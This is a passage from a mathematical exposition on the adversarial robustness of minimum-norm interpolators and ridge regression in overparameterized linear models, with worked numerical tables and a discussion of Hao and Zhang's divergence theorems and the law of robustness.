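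Both quantities of interest can now be written out. Let D = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + τ)². The average squared prediction error in the simpler problem is τ² Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²/(λᵢ + τ)² + (σ² + R)D/n. Setting this equal to R and solving gives

R = [τ² Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²/(λᵢ + τ)² + σ²D/n] / (1 − D/n).

For the squared norm, the identity Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)² = (n − D)/τ removes D altogether:

‖θ̂‖₂² ≈ Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²/(λᵢ + τ) + σ²/τ.

For identity covariance, the equation for τ is n = p/(1 + τ), so τ = γ − 1. The norm formula becomes r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). In the risk formula, D/n = 1/γ, so the risk is r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1). Both results agree with the isotropic limits.

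In any single data set, the exact counterpart of the noise term σ²/τ is σ² · tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), the squared length of the fitted noise averaged over the training noise. Han and Xu estimate τ from the data as 1/tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). In the toy case of one training input (2, 1), XXᵀ is 5, so the estimate of τ is also 5. Noise of +1 produced fitted noise (0.4, 0.2), whose squared length is 1/5, the reciprocal of that estimate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, use the same link to point out that τ can be obtained from the noise part of the squared norm, although the equation for τ usually has to be solved numerically.

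Han and Xu prove these formulas for Gaussian inputs when p and n are proportional (p/n stays between fixed bounds) and both the largest eigenvalue and the average inverse eigenvalue stay bounded. They conjecture that the formulas hold more widely, as long as the ℓ2 risk stays above the order of n^(−1/2). The flat tail with p = n² violates the theorem's conditions, since p/n = n and the average inverse eigenvalue is about p/T. Its error is also too small for the conjecture, because √R is itself of order n^(−1/2).

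Much more is known about the risk alone. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) proves the formula for R up to a factor close to 1, without requiring p and n to be proportional. Earlier results had an additive error, which made them useless when R tends to zero. The flat tail meets the paper's conditions for the noise part of the risk if n is large and p grows no faster than a power of n. The limit of Zhou and colleagues applies directly to the norm. As p tends to infinity with n fixed, it gives a squared norm of about 1 + (n − 1)σ²/T, or 100 for n = 100 and T = σ² = 1. At p = 10,000, slight overlap between the tail parts raises this to 101.

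### The two risks in numbers

This example uses T = 1, σ² = 1 and an ℓ2 attack with α = 0.1. A typical input has squared length 1 + T = 2, so the attack changes it by about 7 percent of its length. The adversarial risks in the table come from substituting the risk R and the norm ‖θ̂‖₂ into the exact formula for Gaussian inputs, whose middle term is 2α√(2/π) · √R · ‖θ̂‖₂.

| | n = 100, p = 10,000 | n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000 |
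|---|---|---|
| Implicit ridge τ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Standard risk R | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Squared norm | 101 | 1,001 |
| Middle term | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Attack term α²‖θ̂‖₂² | 1.01 | 10.01 |
| Adversarial risk | 1.26 | 10.24 |
| Adversarial risk of θ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 100 examples, the interpolator's standard risk is 2 percent of the noise variance. Under attack, its error is 126 times that of the true parameter and exceeds 1, the error from predicting zero for every input. If the number of examples grows tenfold, with p = n² as before, the standard risk falls by a factor of ten and the attack term grows by the same factor. The middle term hardly changes because it depends on the product of R and the squared norm.

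If the target moves with the input instead of staying fixed, the attack acts on θ̂ − θ, whose squared length is about 100. The adversarial risk for n = 100 is still about 1.25.

About 100 of the 101 units of the interpolator's squared norm lie in the tail, so the worst perturbation lies almost entirely there. It shifts the strong feature by 0.01 and each weak feature by about 0.001, a tenth of that feature's standard deviation, and together these shifts move the prediction by 1.0. The tail part of a fresh input is ten times as long as this perturbation, yet it typically moves the prediction by only √(n/p) = 0.1. The perturbation is therefore 100 times as effective per unit of length. This factor is √p, the ratio between the effect of a perturbation aligned with the stored noise and the typical effect of an equally long one in a random direction of p-dimensional space. Hao and Zhang give the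 same explanation in general terms, that the worst-case perturbation destroys the near-orthogonality of the tail features.

The vector θ̂_tail is a sum of the training examples' tail parts, each multiplied by that example's residual. An attacker therefore perturbs a new input by adding a faint mixture of training inputs, weighted by how wrong their labels were.

Discarding the tail weights after training would remove most of the damage. The estimator in *Getting Better from Worse* works this way, keeping only the coefficients of the original features. In the flat-tail model, the strong weight alone has a standard risk of about 0.01 and an adversarial risk of about 0.03. But this predictor no longer fits the training labels, and building it requires knowing which features are junk. (An explicit ridge penalty would also shorten the tail weights, at some cost to the signal.)

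### Keeping the signal or limiting the norm

The estimator recovers a fraction 1/(1 + τ) of the signal, so τ must be much smaller than 1, the variance of the strong feature. But fitting the noise adds σ²/τ to the squared norm, so τ must also not be much smaller than σ². The next table varies the tail sum, with n = 100, p = 10,000, σ² = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Tail sum T | Implicit ridge τ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
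|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1,001 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 101 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 10.9 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 5.8 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The first two rows have almost the same standard risk, but their adversarial risks differ by a factor of more than eight. A very short tail barely shrinks the signal, but the estimator must use large weights to fit the residuals because each tail part is so short. At the other end of the table, the weights are small because most of the signal is gone, and the predictor approaches zero. The best compromise for this attack is near T = 20, where the adversarial risk of 0.19 is still about 19 times the baseline and the standard risk is more than twice that of the T = 1 tail.

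The table varies the tail sum, and the standard risk falls as the norm rises, so a low norm does not indicate a low standard risk here. Wang and colleagues find the opposite relationship in random-feature models, where the standard risk of overparameterized interpolators rises with their norm as the number of features varies.

Could a cleverer choice of tail avoid the conflict? In this model the lost signal alone contributes at least τ²/(1 + τ)² to the standard risk, whatever the shape of the tail. Hence √R ≥ τ/(1 + τ), and rearranging gives

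σ²/τ ≥ σ²(1/√R − 1).

The fitted noise must therefore have squared length at least 9σ² for a standard risk of 0.01, and at least 99σ² for a standard risk of 0.0001. If R tends to zero while σ² stays fixed, the norm must diverge. Letting T grow with n slows this growth. With T = √n, for example, τ is about 1/√n, and the squared norm grows like √n instead of n. With T proportional to n, τ stays constant and the norm stays bounded, but the estimator also misses a constant fraction of the signal, so overfitting is no longer benign.

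At a fixed sample size, low label noise makes the conflict much milder. If σ² is 0.01 instead of 1, the tail with T = 10 gives a squared norm of about 1.01 and an adversarial risk of about 0.03.

### A lower bound for every covariance

The fitted noise can't be made short by rearranging the spectrum, as long as the inputs keep their length. The proof needs neither Gaussian inputs nor large n. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Averaged over the training noise, the fitted noise has squared length

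σ² · tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = σ²(1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ).

The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their harmonic mean, which for these eigenvalues says that

1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ ≥ n²/(s₁ + … + sₙ).

The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of XXᵀ, and the diagonal entries of XXᵀ are the squared lengths of the training inputs. If L² denotes the mean squared length of the training inputs, the trace is nL². The fitted noise therefore adds at least

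n²σ²/(nL²) = nσ²/L²

to the squared norm, for any covariance and any training set of rank n. The noise has mean zero, so on average no cross term with the projected signal can offset it. If the attack budget is a fraction c of the typical input length, α = cL, then

R_adv ≥ α²‖θ̂‖₂² ≥ c²L² · nσ²/L² = c²nσ²,

again on average over the training noise. The length of the inputs has cancelled. With 10,000 training examples, an attack that changes each input by 1 percent of its length adds at least σ² to the squared error. Keeping the cost constant as the training set grows would require the attack to shrink like 1/√n relative to the input.

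The bound also covers every other linear interpolator, because the weights of any interpolator have at least the minimum norm, which makes the attack term at least as large. Interpolators with larger norms can also have a much higher standard risk. Zhou and colleagues prove for their model, when T is negligible relative to n, that the worst interpolator with a norm up to 1.1 times the minimum has a standard risk of 0.21σ² in the limit, while the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk tends to zero.

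Equality holds when all the eigenvalues sᵢ are equal, that is, when the training inputs are exactly orthogonal and equally long. A long flat tail comes close to this, so among inputs of a given length it nearly minimizes the norm needed to fit the noise. In the example with n = 100 and T = 1, the bound is 100/2 = 50 and the actual noise term is 100. The factor of 2 arises because half of the squared input length lies in the strong direction, which can fit only one of the 100 noise values. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap closes when T grows without limit but more slowly than n. The squared norm times the mean squared input length, divided by n, then tends to σ².

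The noise term is far larger when the spectrum is steep. If the eigenvalues of the covariance start at 1/2 and halve at every step, the mean squared input length is 1. For n = 20, the bound is then only 20σ², but the equation for τ gives a noise term of about 1.5 million σ², because the estimator has to fit the last few noise values along directions with almost no variance.

Measuring attacks relative to input length also changes how the tails compare. At α = 0.1, raising T from 1 to 20 reduced the adversarial risk from 1.26 to 0.19. But inputs with T = 20 are more than three times as long, so the same α is only about 2 percent of their length, down from 7 percent. Keeping the attack at 7 percent raises α to 0.32 and the adversarial risk to 0.92. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from weakening the attack relative to the inputs. Scaling the attack with input length is not neutral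 either, because the extra length comes entirely from junk features, and the larger budget also permits a larger change to the one feature that matters.

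## Slowly decaying spectra: the general divergence theorem

The flat tail has a gap between one strong direction and the rest. In many other spectra the variances fall gradually, and the critical index k∗ marks where the tail starts. Hao and Zhang prove that the outcome is the same without a gap. Whenever overfitting is benign and the labels are noisy enough, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero as n grows, while its ℓ2 adversarial risk divided by α² tends to infinity.

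### What the theorem assumes

As in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the inputs have independent coordinates along the principal directions of Σ, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Σ may change with n, so the divergence theorem concerns a sequence of problems.

The coordinate θᵢ of θ along the i-th principal direction has a fixed magnitude and a random sign. The signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and both risks are averages over them. Products such as θ₁θ₂ then average to zero, which leaves one signal term per direction. The standard-risk result therefore holds on average over sign patterns, not for every θ. The divergence holds without random signs because the fitted noise does not involve θ.

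The benign-overfitting condition is easiest to read off the upper bound on standard risk that Hao and Zhang take from earlier work by Tsigler and Bartlett. With high probability over the training inputs, R is at most a constant times

Σ_{i>k∗} λᵢθᵢ² + (T/n)² · Σ_{i≤k∗} θᵢ²/λᵢ + σ²(k∗/n + n/R_k∗).

The four-part condition says that the two signal terms, k∗/n and n/R_k∗ all tend to zero.

| Quantity that must vanish | What it measures |
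|---|---|
| Σ_{i>k∗} λᵢθᵢ² | Signal in the tail, most of which the estimator misses |
| (T/n)² · Σ_{i≤k∗} θᵢ²/λᵢ | Shrinkage of the signal in the strong directions |
| k∗/n | Cost of estimating k∗ strong weights from n examples |
| n/R_k∗ | Effect of the stored noise on ordinary predictions |

The shrinkage term comes from the implicit ridge. A penalty of about T/n reduces the coordinate θᵢ by a fraction of about T/(nλᵢ). Squaring the lost part and multiplying by the variance λᵢ gives (T/n)²θᵢ²/λᵢ.

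The remaining assumption concerns the noise: σ² must be much larger than T/n, in the sense that nσ²/T tends to infinity.

### The proof

An attack with budget α adds at least α²‖θ̂‖₂² to the risk, so it is enough to show that ‖θ̂‖₂ diverges. Averaged over the training noise, the fitted noise contributes σ² · tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) to the squared norm, and the signal's contribution is nonnegative.

To split this trace by direction, let zᵢ be the vector of the n training inputs' coordinates along direction i, each divided by √λᵢ. Then XXᵀ is the sum of the matrices λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and

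tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = tr(XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²) = Σᵢ λᵢ · zᵢᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²zᵢ.

The i-th term, multiplied by σ², is the average squared length of the fitted noise along direction i. It is awkward to bound because zᵢ also appears inside XXᵀ. Let Aᵢ be the matrix XXᵀ with direction i left out. The Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change, gives

λᵢ · zᵢᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²zᵢ = λᵢ · zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (1 + qᵢ)², with qᵢ = λᵢ · zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻¹zᵢ.

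Now zᵢ and Aᵢ are independent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻²zᵢ is at least (zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)²/‖zᵢ‖², and ‖zᵢ‖² is about n. The i-th term is therefore at least about

(1/(nλᵢ)) · (qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ))².

The size of qᵢ depends on the eigenvalues of Aᵢ, for which the proof uses a lemma of Bartlett and colleagues. Once r_k∗ reaches bn, all n eigenvalues of the tail's contribution to XXᵀ are within a constant factor of T. For a single unit vector v, the corresponding quadratic form has mean T and stays close to it because it is a weighted sum of many independent squares. Bartlett and colleagues extend this to all unit vectors by checking a grid of at most 9ⁿ of them.

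The strong directions can raise at most k∗ eigenvalues of Aᵢ far above T, so at least n − k∗ are of order T or smaller. Since k∗ is much smaller than n and zᵢ is independent of Aᵢ, almost all of the length of zᵢ lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. Hence qᵢ is at least of order nλᵢ/T.

For a tail direction, nλᵢ/T is at most n/r_k∗, which is at most 1/b, so the denominator 1 + qᵢ costs only a constant factor. The i-th term is then at least of order (1/(nλᵢ)) · (nλᵢ/T)² = nλᵢ/T². The tail eigenvalues sum to T, so adding up the tail directions gives n/T, and

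E‖θ̂‖₂² ≥ c · nσ²/T

for some constant c, where the average is over the training noise and the signs of θ.

The same lemma gives a shorter argument for the interpolator alone. At least n − k∗ eigenvalues of XXᵀ are no larger than a constant times T, so their reciprocals sum to at least a constant times (n − k∗)/T. The longer argument also shows that a tail direction holds a share of roughly λᵢ/T of the fitted noise, and it still works when the estimator includes a ridge penalty.

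The lemma also gives a bound in the other direction. No eigenvalue of XXᵀ is smaller than a constant fraction of T, and projecting θ cannot lengthen it, so

E‖θ̂‖₂² ≤ ‖θ‖₂² + C · nσ²/T.

This makes the noise condition sharp up to constants. If nσ²/T and ‖θ‖₂ both stay bounded, the norm cannot diverge. The condition is in effect the theorem's conclusion written in terms of σ², and the main difficulty is showing that nσ²/T is the right quantity.

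This condition is usually mild. If the largest eigenvalue is fixed and the strong directions hold a fixed amount of signal, the shrinkage term can vanish only if T/n does. Any fixed noise level then satisfies the condition.

As in the flat-tail example, a larger T raises the standard risk and lowers the norm. The effective rank R_k∗ affects only the standard risk. The bound nσ²/L² from the previous section holds for any covariance. The theorem replaces L², the mean squared input length, with the part of it that lies in the tail.

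Hao and Zhang write that nσ²/T grows superlinearly in nσ². That would require T to shrink, but T grows in both of their example spectra. The constants in the proof are also far too large for numerical use. The appendix takes b above 10¹⁴ even for Gaussian inputs. The approximation σ²/τ from the previous section is better for numerical estimates.

### A power law just steep enough to sum

Hao and Zhang's first example is the infinite spectrum

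λᵢ = i^−(1+1/√n),

with θᵢ² = 1/(i · log²(i + 1)) and σ² = n^(−1/4). Approximating sums by integrals, the eigenvalues after the k-th add up to about √n · k^(−1/√n), and the last factor tends to 1 for the values of k that matter. This gives r_k ≈ k√n, so k∗ is about b√n. The tail sum is T ≈ √n and the effective rank is R_k∗ ≈ bn^(3/2). Both noise terms in the standard risk, k∗/n and n/R_k∗, are of order 1/√n. The squared norm grows like nσ²/T ≈ √n · σ², which is n^(1/4) at their noise level.

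For n = 10,000, the eigenvalues are i^−1.01. The table uses b = 2 for the critical index and Gaussian inputs with α = 0.1 for the adversarial risk. The two risks and the norm are computed from the implicit-ridge formulas in the previous section.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical index k∗ | 199 | 1,999 |
| Tail sum T | 94.8 | 992 |
| Effective rank R_k∗ | 2.0 million | 2.0 billion |
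| Noise variance σ² | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Standard risk | 0.0019 | 0.00006 |
| Squared length of fitted noise | 10.5 | 31.8 |
| Squared norm of θ̂ | 13.6 | 35.1 |
| Adversarial risk | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial risk of θ | 0.034 | 0.034 |

A hundred times more data cuts the standard risk by a factor of about 30 and roughly doubles the adversarial risk. The adversarial risk diverges slowly, partly because the example's noise level falls as n grows. With σ² = 1, the fitted noise would have squared length 105 at n = 10,000 and about 1,007 at n = 1,000,000.

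These values depend on directions that no data set could contain. At n = 10,000, half of the tail sum comes from directions beyond the 10³²-th. If the spectrum stopped after a million directions, the tail sum would be much smaller, and the squared length of the fitted noise would rise from 10.5 to about 170. For this power law, any realistic cut-off increases the norm, although it also worsens the standard risk.

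The speed of the divergence depends on how close the exponent is to 1. Bartlett and colleagues, who introduced this family of spectra, show that overfitting with eigenvalues i^−(1+a) is benign exactly when a tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. With a = n^(−0.9), for example, T is about n^0.9 and the squared norm grows only like n^0.1 · σ². But r₀/n, one of the quantities that must tend to zero for overfitting to be benign, also falls only like n^(−0.1).

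At the other extreme, the norm can grow faster than any power of n. Bartlett and colleagues also consider exponentially decaying eigenvalues with a small constant added to each of the first p, where the added constants sum to S. Overfitting is benign if p is much larger than n, S is much smaller than n, and S/n is not exponentially small in n. For example, S = n · e^(−√n) meets the conditions on S. The tail sum T is then about S, and the squared norm is of order σ² · e^(√n).

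### The spectrum 1/i with a cut-off

The other example has λᵢ = 1/i for i up to p = e^(n^¾), and σ² = 1/log n. The eigenvalues after the k-th sum to about ln(p/k), so T ≈ n^(3/4) and k∗ ≈ bn^(1/4). Their squares sum to about 1/k∗, which gives

R_k∗ ≈ k∗T² ≈ bn^(7/4).

Hao and Zhang print n^(3/2) instead, omitting a factor of k. Bartlett and colleagues' formula for this spectrum omits the same factor. The error doesn't matter here, because n/R_k∗ tends to zero either way. The squared norm grows like n^(1/4)/log n.

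At n = 10,000, this spectrum requires e^1000 features, a number with 435 digits, and the fitted noise still has a squared length of only about 1.1. At n = 100 million, the squared length is about 5.4. The example proves that the theorem's conditions are compatible, but we can learn little from it about data sets of any practical size.

A much earlier cut-off is more informative. Bartlett and colleagues require ln p to grow faster than √n for this spectrum, but once the missing factor is restored, p only needs to grow faster than n. With p = n² and n = 10,000, there are 100 million features and the implicit ridge is about 0.00117. Fitted noise adds 0.094σ² to the standard risk and 857σ² to the squared norm. As n grows with p = n², the standard risk falls slowly, roughly like 1/ln n, while the squared norm grows almost in proportion to n.

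### When the labels have no noise

Without label noise, θ̂ is a projection of θ, so its norm is at most ‖θ‖₂, and Hao and Zhang call such an estimate always robust. More precisely, its adversarial risk is at most (√R + α‖θ‖₂)², which approaches the baseline α²‖θ‖₂² as the standard risk R vanishes. The estimate is then about as robust as θ itself, which may not be robust enough. Donhauser and colleagues show that a ridge penalty can reduce adversarial risk even when the labels are noise-free, so the estimate need not be the best available.

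The two-sided bound on the norm covers the cases in between. In the power-law example at n = 10,000, T/n is about 0.0095 and ‖θ‖₂² is about 3.4. Fitting noise with variance σ² = 0.0095 would add only about 1 to the squared norm, while at σ² = 0.1 the noise contributes about three times as much as the signal. For a fixed spectrum, the damage therefore depends on the size of σ² relative to T‖θ‖₂²/n rather than on whether there is any noise.

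### Units of measurement

The noise condition compares σ², in squared units of the label, with T/n, in squared units of the inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 multiplies T by 100 and divides the weights by 10. In the power-law example at n = 10,000, this would reduce the squared length of the fitted noise from 10.5 to 0.105, but it would not change the standard risk or the four parts of the benign-overfitting condition.

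Rescaling the inputs by a factor that grows with n can change whether nσ²/T tends to infinity, though a constant factor such as 10 cannot. If the inputs in the power-law example are multiplied by n^(1/8), T becomes about n^(3/4), and nσ²/T stays near 1 instead of growing like n^(1/4). The noise condition then fails, and the adversarial risk divided by α² no longer diverges, even though every prediction on an unattacked input is unchanged. Dividing the inputs by a growing factor instead makes ‖θ‖₂ diverge, and the true parameter becomes as fragile as the theorem shows the estimator to be. The theorem is informative when ‖θ‖₂ stays bounded and the inputs keep a fixed scale, for example with the largest eigenvalue set to 1, as in Bartlett and colleagues' paper.

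The ratio of the estimator's squared norm to the baseline's, ‖θ̂‖₂²/‖θ‖₂², avoids the problem because it is the same in any units. It diverges if and only if nσ²/(T‖θ‖₂²) does. In the power-law example, it is 4.0 at n = 10,000 and 10.4 at n = 1,000,000.

Another remedy is to set the attack budget as a fraction c of the typical input length L. By the covariance-free bound of the previous section, the attack term is then at least c²nσ², whatever the units of the inputs. But the baseline, the adversarial risk of the true parameter, becomes c²L²‖θ‖₂², and L² need not stay bounded. In the power-law example L² is about √n, so the premise that the true parameter is robust eventually fails under relative attacks. With an attack of 1 percent of the input length, its adversarial risk is 0.034 at n = 10,000 and 0.34 at n = 1,000,000. At n = 100 million it would be about 3.4, which exceeds the signal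 variance of about 2.4.

### Why more features lowered the risk before

Two seemingly contradictory results follow from the same expression, nσ²/T. With features of equal variance, adding features at a fixed sample size reduced the ℓ2 adversarial risk, while the theorem shows overparameterized interpolators becoming increasingly fragile.

In the isotropic model the tail includes the whole spectrum, so T = p. With n = 300 and σ² = 1, going from 600 to 3,000 features raises T fivefold, and the squared length of the fitted noise falls from 1 to 0.11. It falls by more than a factor of five because at p = 2n the training inputs still overlap a good deal. The theorem instead considers a sequence in which n grows faster than T, so the amount of noise to be fitted grows faster than the tail's capacity to absorb it.

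The theorem also does not cover the isotropic model, because overfitting is never benign in that model. All of its signal is in the tail, so Σ_{i>k∗} λᵢθᵢ² equals ‖θ‖₂² and does not vanish.

The effect of adding features on the norm therefore depends on whether they increase T, as they do here, or only divide the same T among more features, as in the flat-tail example.

### The law of robustness

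Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving a "seemingly natural conjecture" that overparameterization with benign overfitting should also help robustness. The conjecture is drawn from work on the law of robustness. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data too well. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the prediction function, and for a linear model it equals ‖θ̂‖₂.

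Their setting has n examples with d-dimensional inputs of length about 1, labels between −1 and 1, and a class of functions described by P parameters of moderate size. (They write p for the number of parameters.) With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least

(ε/σ) · √(nd/P),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A function with a bounded slope therefore needs about nd parameters to fit the noise, whereas n are generally enough for a fit of any kind.

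The proof uses isoperimetry, the property that a function with a small slope is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional distribution. Suppose the labels are random signs. A function with slope at most ℓ that matches them exactly must take both values −1 and 1, but isoperimetry implies that at least one of these values has probability only of order exp(−d/ℓ²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is then about exp(−nd/ℓ²). A class with P parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(P) functions. For one of them to match all the labels, P must be at least about nd/ℓ², so ℓ must be at least about √(nd/P).

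For a linear model the number of parameters equals the input dimension. The ratio d/P is 1, however many features there are, and an exact fit has ε = σ². The law then gives

‖θ̂‖₂ ≥ σ√n,

again up to constants and logarithms. This is the covariance-free bound nσ²/L² for inputs of length 1. So far from predicting that a large linear interpolator will be robust, the law predicts that its norm diverges. In the law's terms a linear model is never overparameterized enough, since it has d parameters where a smooth fit would need about nd.

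However, the spectra that make overfitting benign satisfy isoperimetry only weakly. A Gaussian input concentrates according to its largest variance λ₁, so the law's bound for a linear model becomes σ√(n/(pλ₁)), which equals σ√n when all variances are 1/p. In the flat-tail example with n = 100 and p = 10,000, scaling the inputs to length 1 gives λ₁ = 1/2. For σ = 1, the bound is then about 0.14 before constants, while the estimator's actual norm is about 14.

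*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains a bound of order ε√(n/P), which is below 1 for every overparameterized linear model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a generic concentration bound only for slopes below a threshold, which is about 1.4 in the flat-tail example. So for benign spectra, the divergence follows from the eigenvalue argument, not from the law of robustness.

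The theorem is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's results. They prove that a smooth fit requires many parameters, and they construct smooth interpolators with about nd parameters by placing a small bump at each training input. Neither result implies that a training method will find a smooth interpolator, or that a large model is robust because it is large. Bubeck and Sellke call the interplay between their law and generalization error an open problem.

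They do come close to the conjecture in one passage, which they label as speculative. They suggest that robust models for ImageNet, a large image-classification data set, might not exist yet because networks were a couple of orders of magnitude too small. A reader could infer from this that scale would be enough for robustness. Hao and Zhang's theorem is a clear counterexample to that inference for linear models, but it does not contradict the law or its proof.

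Also, in both results the problem comes from fitting the training data below the noise level. The law applies only to models that do this, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid its conclusion.

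## Adding a ridge penalty: when it repairs the damage

The minimum-norm interpolator becomes fragile because it fits the label noise exactly. Ridge regression with a penalty λ > 0 gives up the exact fit. Its solution is

θ̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The penalty shrinks the weights that fit noise, but it also shrinks the signal, and the balance between these effects varies widely with the spectrum.

The formulas of the worked example carry over with small changes. The equation for τ becomes, in the form that Laitinen Imanov and colleagues give,

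Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) = n(1 − λ/τ),

so τ now combines the explicit penalty with the one that the tail supplies. The formula for the standard risk R keeps its form. The squared norm is

‖θ̂_λ‖₂² ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ²θᵢ²/(λᵢ + τ)² + ((σ² + R)/n) · Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)².

### The flat tail: a cheap repair

In the earlier flat-tail example, with n = 100, p = 10,000, T = 1, σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, the true parameter's adversarial risk is 0.01.

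| Penalty λ | Combined ridge τ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 101 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 25.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 7.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 1.85 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.038 | 0.92 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A penalty of λ = 0.089 cuts the adversarial risk by a factor of 20 and slightly lowers the standard risk. It multiplies the tail weights by roughly T/(T + nλ), here about 0.1, so their squared length drops from 100 to about 1. The strong weight shrinks only by a factor of 1/(1 + τ), or 0.91, where τ is about λ + T/n in this model.

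Lengthening the tail to T = 10 also gave τ = 0.1, but the squared norm was 10.9. The signal shrinks equally in both cases, but the interpolator still has to fit every label, while the ridge estimator leaves about nine tenths of each residual unfitted.

Tuning the ridge penalty on clean data gives a value too small to minimize adversarial risk. The standard risk is lowest near λ = 0.025, where the adversarial risk is still about 0.15.

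With λ = 1/√n and p = n², the repair improves as n grows. The lost signal is about 1/n, the same order as the interpolator's total standard risk of about 2/n, and the stored noise adds only about 1 to the squared norm at any sample size. For n = 1,000, ridge has a standard risk of 0.0019 and an adversarial risk of 0.030, compared with 0.0020 and 10.24 for the interpolator. In the limit of large n, the adversarial risk is twice the baseline.

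### When every penalty has a price

Hao and Zhang prove a second theorem about spectra in which no such cheap repair exists. It assumes benign overfitting and labels noisy enough for the interpolator's norm to diverge, and adds a condition of three parts. The first part uses a new quantity, the cross effective rank:

s_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ²) · (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / (‖θ‖₂² λₖ₊₁²).

The quantity s_k equals the effective rank r_k multiplied by Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ² / (λₖ₊₁‖θ‖₂²), a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction is close to 1 if most of the signal sits just beyond direction k, and zero if there is no signal beyond k. A large s_k therefore requires both a long tail and signal in that tail.

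Let m be the larger of k∗/n and n/R_k∗, the two noise terms in the interpolator's standard risk, and let w∗ be the first index at which s_w reaches n√m. The condition requires the following.

- The index w∗ comes before k∗, so that the cross effective rank is already large among the strong directions.
- For every strong direction i whose variance λᵢ becomes infinitely larger than λ_{k∗+1}, a penalty of size λᵢ loses infinitely more signal than a penalty of size λ_{k∗+1}.
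- The noise is weak enough that, at a penalty of λ_w∗, it adds a vanishing amount to the squared norm.

Under these assumptions, for every penalty λ > 0 and every budget α > 0,

R(θ̂_λ) / (‖θ‖₂² · R(θ̂₀)) + R_adv(θ̂_λ)/α² → ∞,

where θ̂₀ is the interpolator. The proof treats small, large and intermediate penalties separately.

A penalty of at most T/n is no larger than the implicit ridge that the tail already applies. The squared norm is still at least of order nσ²/T, so the adversarial risk diverges as before.

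A penalty at or above the top eigenvalue λ₁ shrinks even the strongest direction by a constant factor, so the standard risk stays above a constant fraction of the signal variance θᵀΣθ.

Intermediate penalties need a finer argument. The directions with variance below λ lose most of their signal, which adds at least a constant times Σ_{λᵢ<λ} λᵢθᵢ² to the standard risk. The fitted noise in these directions has squared length at least a constant times (σ²/(nλ²)) · Σ_{λᵢ<λ} λᵢ. Raising λ increases the first quantity and reduces the second, so Hao and Zhang multiply them. The product is about σ²‖θ‖₂²/n times a cross effective rank, and for penalties below λ_w∗ it is at least of order σ²‖θ‖₂²√m. Noise contributes only order σ²m to the interpolator's standard risk. If that contribution dominates, then the relative standard risk R(θ̂_λ)/(‖θ‖₂²R(θ̂₀)) times the squared norm is at least of order 1/√m,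 which diverges, so the two factors cannot both stay bounded. The second part of the condition covers the case in which lost signal dominates the interpolator's risk, and penalties between λ_w∗ and λ₁, where too much signal is lost.

The flat tail is an exception because it fails the first part of the condition. It has k∗ = 1 and m = 0.01, so the cross effective rank s₀ at index 0 would have to reach 100 · √0.01 = 10, but it is only 2. From index 1 onwards the cross effective rank is zero because the tail contains no signal, so w∗ does not exist. With p = n², the threshold grows like √n while s₀ stays at 2, so more data widens the gap.

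Hao and Zhang acknowledge this kind of exception. If the eigenvalues or the signal weights drop quickly, they write, keeping the first few directions and discarding the rest gives both accuracy and robustness, but in practice nobody knows where to cut. In the flat-tail example, though, a ridge penalty does nearly as well without a cut, and only its size has to be chosen. Hao and Zhang also point out that the trade-off can disappear if ‖θ‖₂ tends to zero, since shrinking a weak signal adds little error.

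### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares rates. It rules out a penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded while the standard risk falls as fast as the interpolator's (up to the factor ‖θ‖₂²). It does not rule out a penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded while the standard risk falls to zero more slowly. The abstract is worded more strongly: under suitable conditions the two risks "cannot both be small at the same time" for any choice of penalty. Read literally, that does not follow. (The explanation printed after the theorem adds to the confusion, because it asks for the ratio of standard risks to tend to infinity where the argument needs it to stay bounded.)

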